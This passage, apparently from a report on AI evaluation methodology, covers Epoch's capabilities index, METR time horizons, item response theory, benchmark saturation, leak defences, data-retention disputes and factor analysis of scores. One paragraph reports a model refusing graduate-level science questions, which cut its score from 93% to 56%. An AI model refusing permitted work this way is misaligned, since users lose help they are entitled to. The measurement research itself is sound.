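where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. To fix the zero and the unit, the team gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

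The fit ignores release dates and computing power, so the trend over time is not built into it. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

When Ho and colleagues changed the minimum number of benchmarks per model, the index's results stayed very similar. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, compared with 71% on those with more than 25. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable and probably too high, because few models had yet scored well on them.

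Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is a failure of measurement invariance between companies. It is mild enough that one number still predicts most scores, but it can determine the order in a close ranking, such as Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1. Zhu found that one factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation among 12 benchmarks, which also leaves room for such differences.

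Using whole benchmarks also gives their makers some influence over how much each benchmark counts. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would give it about twice the weight in the fit without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to work with individual items, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

They also tested whether the index could detect a sudden speed-up in progress. In simulations with moderate noise, their procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. However, in simulations of steady progress, the procedure still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. From the real scores, they estimated that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024, a 1.95-fold increase that was just under their threshold of 2.

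Epoch publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different zero and unit and puts GPT-5 at about 150. People use it to argue about how fast AI is improving. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on the index fits that rate.

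A bend in the index would be weak evidence by itself, given the high rate of false alarms in the simulations. METR had other evidence, but outsiders can't weigh most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 2.65 or 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the models. METR's scale uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures.

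Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores the answers. About four software engineers typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and 120 minutes combine to 60. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

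Each AI system then attempts each task several times. METR's curve is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time stands in for difficulty:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for the task. The AI's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 64 minutes and a slope *a* of 0.6. It would solve 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks that take a person four and a quarter hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be only 13 minutes. The horizon is not the time that the AI spends working, which METR's calculation ignores.

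With this design, METR can add harder tasks by timing people on them, even if no earlier model could have solved any. Human time links the old and new tasks in place of anchor items. The link is sound only if METR times people of similar skill on short and long tasks, and if human time predicts difficulty for AI equally well at all task lengths.

Human time doesn't predict AI success well on every kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian report that it does on METR's software tasks, but that METR found a low correlation on tasks that involve understanding videos. Another team also found a low correlation on a broad range of economically relevant work. A horizon therefore describes a model's ability only on the kind of task tested.

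METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) gives its latest figures. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months averages a doubling every 4.2 months, so either growth has sped up or the new tasks give somewhat shorter horizons than the old ones would.

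Epoch's index offers a rough check. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score, *C*, predicts its horizon in minutes as e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). This explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. If the best models had kept gaining 0.55 units a year after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the formula would give a horizon of about 40 hours by November 2026, or 26 to 73 hours allowing for uncertainty in the growth rate. METR's 27 hours is at the low end of that range, a reasonable result for an extrapolation to tasks that METR had yet to add.

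### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. When METR updated its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The added tasks still lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

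*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, guessed human completion times and a nearly saturated suite. When a model succeeds at almost every task, a few failures determine its horizon, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%.

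Twenty attempts at one task provide far less information than one attempt at each of 20 tasks, because a system's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In 83% of the cases that Nguyen and Fithian examined, repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The standard curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the suite's tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% change is small compared with Opus 4.6's interval and equals about five weeks of progress at the current pace. But because the mistake affected recent models more, it also changed the trend.

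Errors in the human times mostly have little effect on the doubling time. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

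METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could still distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Suppose a task timed at 16 hours would have taken METR's usual testers 32. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 would then really be a rise from one hour to 32. That is five doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be 20% shorter than the published one.

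Kinniment and colleagues found that models also usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested to set the standard on its coding and optimization tasks. The tasks that models still struggle with often have no answer that a program can check, so METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

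Open-ended tasks are harder to put on the time scale because two people can finish the same assignment in the same time and produce work of very different quality. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, so it is not a time horizon for research in general.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Equal distances on either scale represent equal progress in an exact sense only if every item has the same discrimination. If that discrimination is 1, a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success on every item by 2.7. If discriminations differ, the effect of the same gain depends on the item. It multiplies the odds by 1.6 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 7.4 on an item with a discrimination of 2. Epoch's benchmarks have different slopes, so a one-point gain on its index doesn't multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark.

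Even with equal discriminations, the equal steps on the ability scale come from the choice of formula. With a discrimination of 1, the formula can be rewritten as *P* = *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* = e^θ and *B* = e^*b*. Three AI models released a year apart, with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the θ scale, have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the *A* scale. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. Both formulas make exactly the same predictions, so no set of test answers can show which description is right.

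Epoch's index and METR's horizon are related in nearly this way. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.55 index units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential curve on METR's therefore show largely the same trend, with different units on the vertical axis. It is a mistake to cite METR's chart as proof that progress is explosive, or Epoch's as proof that it is gradual.

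Time horizons have a real advantage over index points because hours exist outside the test, but that doesn't make hours a measure of ability. Cotra puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. If ability rose in proportion to hours, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. Counting doublings gives a more sensible comparison. The horizon doubled 1.3 times in that update, and about six times between GPT-4, at four minutes, and Opus 4.5.

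Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves instead of a straight line to the relation between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

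This barely affects how well METR's chart records ability. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have produced a good ability scale on which some of the values in minutes are wrong. It is unknown whether this holds beyond 30 hours, because the relation could flatten or steepen again for tasks nobody has built yet.

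The problem of units also affects claims that progress has sped up. If longer tasks are barely harder over some stretch of the scale, a model improving at a constant rate will pass through it quickly, and its horizon will seem to jump. The choice of tasks can also make progress seem to speed up. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark with less early data. Epoch's index and METR's suite both lean toward subjects in which developers can train models on automatically checked answers, so a speed-up on both is weaker confirmation than a speed-up on two unrelated measures.

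Equal gains on a test scale may also not correspond to equal gains in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from Epoch's index with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, OpenAI's internal horizon would lag by about 18 months at the current pace but would double just as fast. But Naam reports that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so a doubling on the chart has recently corresponded to less than a doubling inside the company.

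Nguyen and Fithian suggest a way to report progress without settling the question of units. They fix a few task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, and plot each new model's chance of success at each length. For the model with a slope of 0.6, a doubling of the horizon would look like this:

| Human time for the task | Horizon of 64 minutes | Horizon of 128 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 77% | 86% |
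| 64 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| 256 minutes | 23% | 35% |

The same doubling raises the success rate from 77% to 86% for someone whose tasks take 15 minutes, and from 50% to 65% for someone whose tasks take an hour. The 9-point gain on the shorter tasks removes more than a third of failures, while the 15-point gain on the longer tasks removes less than a third. Which gain is worth more depends on how serious a failure is for each person.

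## Replacing test items as they saturate or leak

When researchers can put different tests on a common scale, a suite's makers can replace items and keep new scores comparable with old ones. They still have to decide which items to replace and when, and to find new ones that developers haven't trained their models on.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and differences may reappear as models improve. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite ARC-AGI version 1 as a benchmark that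 stagnated and then recovered.

Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, index = e^(−*R*²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the team treats a test with *n* items as if it had √*n*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The formula treats the set as about 22 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. Counting all 500 problems would give a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which the team would call low. Switching to the full count moves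 82% of the 60 benchmarks into a different one of the five bands but hardly changes their order. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests with more items were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a lower value when a test has more items, even if the scores are the same. With 16 times as many items, an index of 0.8 would fall to 0.41.

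Several features expected to slow saturation made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as those with multiple-choice questions. Private benchmarks resisted saturation no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

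Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the team cites ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. ARC-AGI has since stopped separating the leading models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models at exactly 98.5% on version 1, which gives an index of 1.

### How much information an item carries

Saturation happens item by item. In the logistic model used to put tests on one scale, an item's information about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of solving it. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1:

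| Success rate on the items | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 160 |
| 95% | 0.048 | about 530 |
| 99% | 0.010 | about 2,500 |

An item that a model solves 95% of the time carries about a fifth as much information as one it solves half the time, because a small gain in ability hardly changes the result. A gain of 0.2 units in ability raises a 50% success rate by five points but a 95% rate by less than one. An item so hard that the model solves it only 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 95% of the time.

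Items that separate models sharply also go out of date sooner. When an item's difficulty matches a model's ability, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. Once the model is three units above the difficulty of both items, the sharper item gives only about a fifth as much information as the other.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model of benchmarks that also accounts for leaks. In it, an item is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models. Its usefulness falls in proportion to its exposure, reaching zero when every developer has trained on it, even if its difficulty is perfectly matched.

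### Adaptive testing and the case for easy items

Adaptive testing uses this result to choose items for each model. The test starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and then picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. It updates the estimate after each answer and stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

Suppose 100 items with a discrimination of 1 are spread evenly over ten units of difficulty. Together they provide a total information of about 10 for a model in the middle of the range. Forty items matched to the model's level would provide just as much (40 × 0.25), so an adaptive test could be 60% shorter. That would save a lot of time when each item is a game or a day-long software task.

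The original 100 items couldn't supply such a test, because only about ten of them lie within half a unit of any level. Having 40 near every level would take a bank of about 400 items. A bank that size can test both weak and strong models, and as models improve, its makers mainly have to add harder items.

Adaptive testing has two weaknesses for AI. The leading models would all get many of the same hard items, so those items would leak first. Choosing at random among several items that are nearly equally informative spreads the exposure. More seriously, adaptive testing assumes that a model that solves hard items would also solve easy ones, which does not hold for models with uneven abilities. A model that did well early on would never get the easy items it might fail. Test makers can run a separate adaptive test for each ability, but they also need a fixed set of easy items that every model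 takes.

This set can be small. Suppose the previous model solves 99% of a group of easy items and its successor solves only 90%. If the makers draw 30 of these items and investigate whenever a model fails two or more, they would catch the decline 82% of the time. A model that still solves 99% would trigger a false alarm only 4% of the time.

Items that are easy for the leading models also serve as anchors for older and smaller ones. Version 1 of ARC-AGI no longer separates the leaders, but it still separates other models. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on it in October 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%.

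### What each defense against leaks stops

| Defense | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Memorizing the answers | Training on similar items; leaks during testing |
| Fresh, dated items | Memorizing anything published before the model's training ended | Training on the format; looking answers up online |
| Generated variants | Memorizing one exact wording or set of numbers | Learning the template |
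| Held-out items unlike the public ones | Training on close copies of the public items | Training on a very wide range of tasks; leaks during testing |

Keeping test items secret protects the answers, but developers can still train on puzzles in the same format. The foundation behind ARC-AGI suspects that training on look-alike puzzles raised scores on its first two versions. The Decoder suggests that something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 5, which set a record on version 3 in July 2026. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so annotators could have labeled useful actions and failed attempts in similar games, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploration. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. The lack of a clear lead is consistent with training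 aimed at ARC's format, but the two tests may also require different skills.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. Outside researchers could audit the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret while publishing the procedures, including who wrote the items and how the makers check for leaks. Makers can also publish retired items, which allows a late audit but gives developers more examples of the format.

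LiveBench regularly adds new questions as a defense against leaks. A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended, although a model released a year later could have. New questions don't prevent saturation either. In the data from Akhtar and colleagues, LiveBench's top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%, giving it a saturation index of 0.99. LiveCodeBench, a similar test for programming, had an index of 0.77. New batches can also differ in difficulty, so a change in the score may come from the questions unless the makers keep some old questions as anchors.

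**Generated variants** take little effort to produce, since a program can change the names and numbers in a question indefinitely. But a developer can generate them too, and Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between templated benchmarks and others. Variants can also differ in difficulty, as they did for one spatial puzzle in Humanity's First Exam. Benchmark makers therefore have to estimate each variant's difficulty separately, or at least draw enough variants for the differences to average out.

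**Held-out items of a different kind**, such as most of the private games in ARC-AGI-3, protect best of the four against training on look-alikes, but they make a gap between public and private scores harder to interpret.

Even when public and private items are similar, small leaks are hard to detect from total scores. Suppose a model solves 60% of the items it hasn't seen and all of the items that have leaked. If a tenth of an old set has leaked, the model would score 64% on that set and 60% on a fresh set of equal difficulty. The makers would need about 1,100 items in each set to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

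ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have been exposed. This check stops working when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, because the gap then disappears whether or not any tasks have leaked.

### The data-retention case

A secret item stops being fully secret when a tester sends it to a company's servers. ARC Prize therefore requires providers to agree to zero data retention, under which they keep neither the prompts nor the model's answers. It admits that some leakage is still possible, and relies on releasing a new version with fresh tasks roughly every year.

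In June 2026, Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 conflicted with this rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, and a log that reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

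According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on these terms and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Anthropic says that it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, and there is no evidence that it would have trained on the puzzles. But ARC Prize had no way to check, and a leak can't be reversed. Refusing was reasonable because the set had only 55 games and every later official score would depend on them. The refusal delayed an official score for one of the strongest public models. Outsiders can't verify a promise of zero retention either, so the rule reduces the risk without removing it.

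Commercial pressure soon changed the terms. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that would monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). It also announced a system that would store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. In November, ARC Prize listed scores for Fable 5.2 on all three versions.

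Evaluators can't assume that customers with more bargaining power will want the same terms next time. Evaluators could reserve a few secret items for models whose terms are unacceptable, and retire each item after using it. Ten games would give only a rough score, but evaluators would have it at launch without using the main set.

### When to retire an item

Without a retirement rule, a test can stay in use after it stops distinguishing between models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024. Test makers need item-level data to spot such problems in individual items, and the paper's archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items.

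When all the leading models solve an item nearly every time, the suite's makers should move it to the set of easy items rather than delete it. They should stop scoring a leaked item immediately. When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, experts should check the key before anyone calls the item hard. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Replacing the tasks that models solved would have left a higher share of broken ones.

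Refusals need to be recorded separately from wrong answers, because an item that a model's safety filter blocks looks like a hard one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a graduate-level science test when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Test makers who treated those refusals as wrong answers would keep many easy items, believing they were hard.

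Makers should start a new version of a benchmark when it meets both parts of Akhtar and colleagues' definition, meaning that the top models are indistinguishable and score near the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable at 40%, the makers should first check for faulty items and add more sound ones of similar difficulty, because the next generation of models may separate without any other change. The ARC Prize contest had a simpler trigger. Faisal reports that passing 85% on version 2 unlocked the Grand Prize and ended a contest format that began in 2024. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce, but reaching it doesn't show whether the test still separates entrants.

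Whatever the triggers are, benchmark makers should publish them before results come in, because this leaves less room for favoritism. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever controls a benchmark can favor one company by choosing which items to include and when to retire unfavorable ones.

### Linking versions and recording changes

Retiring solved items lowers percentage scores even when no model has changed, so test makers should report results both as percentages and on the common scale. They should draw replacements from the same defined body of tasks, because otherwise routine maintenance becomes adversarial selection.

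Test makers can link the versions by running the same models on both. ARC Prize's results page includes eight models from October and November 2026 that scored below 98.5% on version 1 and also took version 2. If we treat each version as a single item with a discrimination of 1, Claude Haiku 5.5's scores of 89.0% and 61.3% put version 2 about 1.6 units above version 1 in difficulty. Five other models give estimates between 1.6 and 1.8. The two weakest models, Beam 1.0 and Nemotron, give 2.2 and 2.7, although Nemotron solved so few version 2 puzzles that its estimate is very uncertain. A single scale fits the mid-scoring models well, but linking the versions through one weak model would have overstated the difference in difficulty.

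Replacing only part of a test at each update keeps more items in common between versions. If the makers replace the oldest fifth of the items each time, neighboring versions share 80% of their items, but versions five updates apart share none. Comparing those two versions requires a chain of five links, each connecting one version to the next. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 units, the whole chain has a standard error of about 0.22. Keeping a few items in every version as anchors would shorten the chain, but those items are the most likely to leak, so the makers should regularly compare results on them with results on newer items.

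The record of changes should list when each item entered and left the test, why it left, any corrections to its answer key, and which companies' servers have received it and on what terms. It should also list changes to the harness and the instructions. When ARC Prize reworded its standard instructions for version 3 in 2026, it published the exact change but did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that doing so would cost $40,000. At that rate, retesting two of them would have cost about $13,000 and shown how much the new wording mattered.

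### The rising cost of new items

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement costs grow faster than models' abilities. A useful item has to be near the limit of what the best models can do, and fewer and fewer people can write one with a reliable answer. Hiring ten thousand ordinary annotators doesn't help, because most of their items would be too easy. Private benchmark makers will also spend too little, because regulators, researchers and customers benefit from a good benchmark without paying for it.

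The evidence comes from the hiring platform micro1 and covers more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that difficult work costs more. It doesn't show that costs accelerate as difficulty rises, an assumption of the model, and the tasks included much more than writing benchmark items.

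The cost of writing a question that models can't answer correctly can rise steeply as fewer attempts succeed, even if experts' pay stays the same. For Humanity's Last Exam, about one in five attempts produced such a question. If an attempt costs $100, each such question costs about $500. If only one attempt in 50 succeeds, the cost is $5,000, not including checking the answer.

Some useful items don't require rare experts. Ordinary people can solve the puzzles in Humanity's First Exam and the games in ARC-AGI, and most of the cost of these items is in design and testing. Test makers can use such items only where models are still weak at things people find easy. In research mathematics, where models already solve problems that take specialists weeks, test makers may have to use unsolved problems and pay experts to judge the solutions rather than to write the items.

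## Testing what a score measures and predicts

Adding new items keeps a benchmark difficult but doesn't show that it measures the ability it is named for. Test makers can look for four kinds of evidence that it does. Experts can judge whether the items require that ability and little else. Correlations among items and tests can suggest how many abilities the scores reflect. Scores should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same ability than with measures of different abilities. They should also predict something outside the test, such as how often a client accepts a model's work.

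### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how often benchmark papers provide such evidence. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

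| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability or behavior it measures | 78% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compares the benchmark with similar ones | 35% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The 53% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued for their design. The coding was also fairly subjective. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

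Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, sample tasks representatively, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Representative sampling is easy to get wrong. For example, the AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses those problems doesn't test whether a model struggles with larger numbers.

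To measure only one ability, test makers have to check the other abilities an item requires. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed demanded a specific output format, which can cause a model to make errors. They suggest testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and allowing retries. They consider GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

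### Finding abilities in a table of correlations

Experts can say which abilities an item seems to need, but not whether models fail it because they lack them. Factor analysis looks for abilities in the scores instead. It assumes that tests correlate because they depend on a few shared abilities, called factors, and works backward from the correlations. Suppose many models take four tests, with these results:

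| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Science | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

If we scale each of the four tests to a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The combination that captures the most variance weights all four tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9, or 72.5% of the total. The next one contrasts mathematics and science with coding and tool use and has a variance of 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9, or 22.5%. These combinations are called principal components. Factor analysis in the strict sense also sets aside the variance that belongs to only one test.

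The tests clearly form two pairs, even though a first component with 72.5% of the variance looks like strong evidence for one general ability. A common rule keeps only components whose variance is greater than 1, the variance of a single test. Applying it here would discard the contrast between the pairs and leave only one ability.

Subtracting the first component leaves correlations of 0.64 within each pair and −0.82 between the pairs. Because the component weights all four tests equally, what remains of each model's scores adds up to zero, so some correlations have to be negative. For *n* such tests, the correlations average about −1/(*n* − 1). The negative values therefore don't mean that getting better at coding makes a model worse at mathematics.

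In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this subtraction for 19 models and five benchmarks and found an average correlation between benchmarks of −0.24. Five equally related tests would give −0.25, so we can't learn anything about the models from the average. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53).

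### One general ability or several

A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66% for language models. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were so similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

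Other studies have found more factors, and one found eight. Zhu notes that the count depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, as well as on the data.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They scored each structure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, where guessing scores 0.5. A single general factor scored 0.90. The team adopted a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which scored 0.95. Letting the separate factors correlate gave the closest fit to the correlations in the data, but the prediction score fell to 0.77, probably because this structure, the most flexible, had fitted noise.

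Some items remained correlated even after Hardy and colleagues accounted for these factors. A benchmark of 1,000 such items therefore provides less information than 1,000 independent questions would. Many entries on the leaderboard are also modified versions of the same few originals, so the number of independent models is well below 4,000.

Even a clear general factor has two possible explanations, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability that helps with everything. In the "contingent" explanation, they have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation in a borderline second component, on which Claude models stood out as good at agentic tasks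 but weaker at vision and mathematics.

The reason abilities rise together matters when shortening an evaluation suite. If they do so only because developers invest in all of them, a benchmark that looks redundant today could become informative when one company changes its priorities.

### How size and date imitate a general ability

Newer and larger models do better on almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose release date explains 70% of the variance on each of five tests, and the remaining 30% is uncorrelated across tests. Any two tests then correlate at 0.7, and the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5 = 76% of the variance. But among models released on the same day, a model's score on one test would not help predict its scores on the others.

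Release date explains only part of this pattern. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. Differences in model size could still explain some of what remains, since companies often release small and large versions together.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined model size using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. Controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and partly tracked model size.

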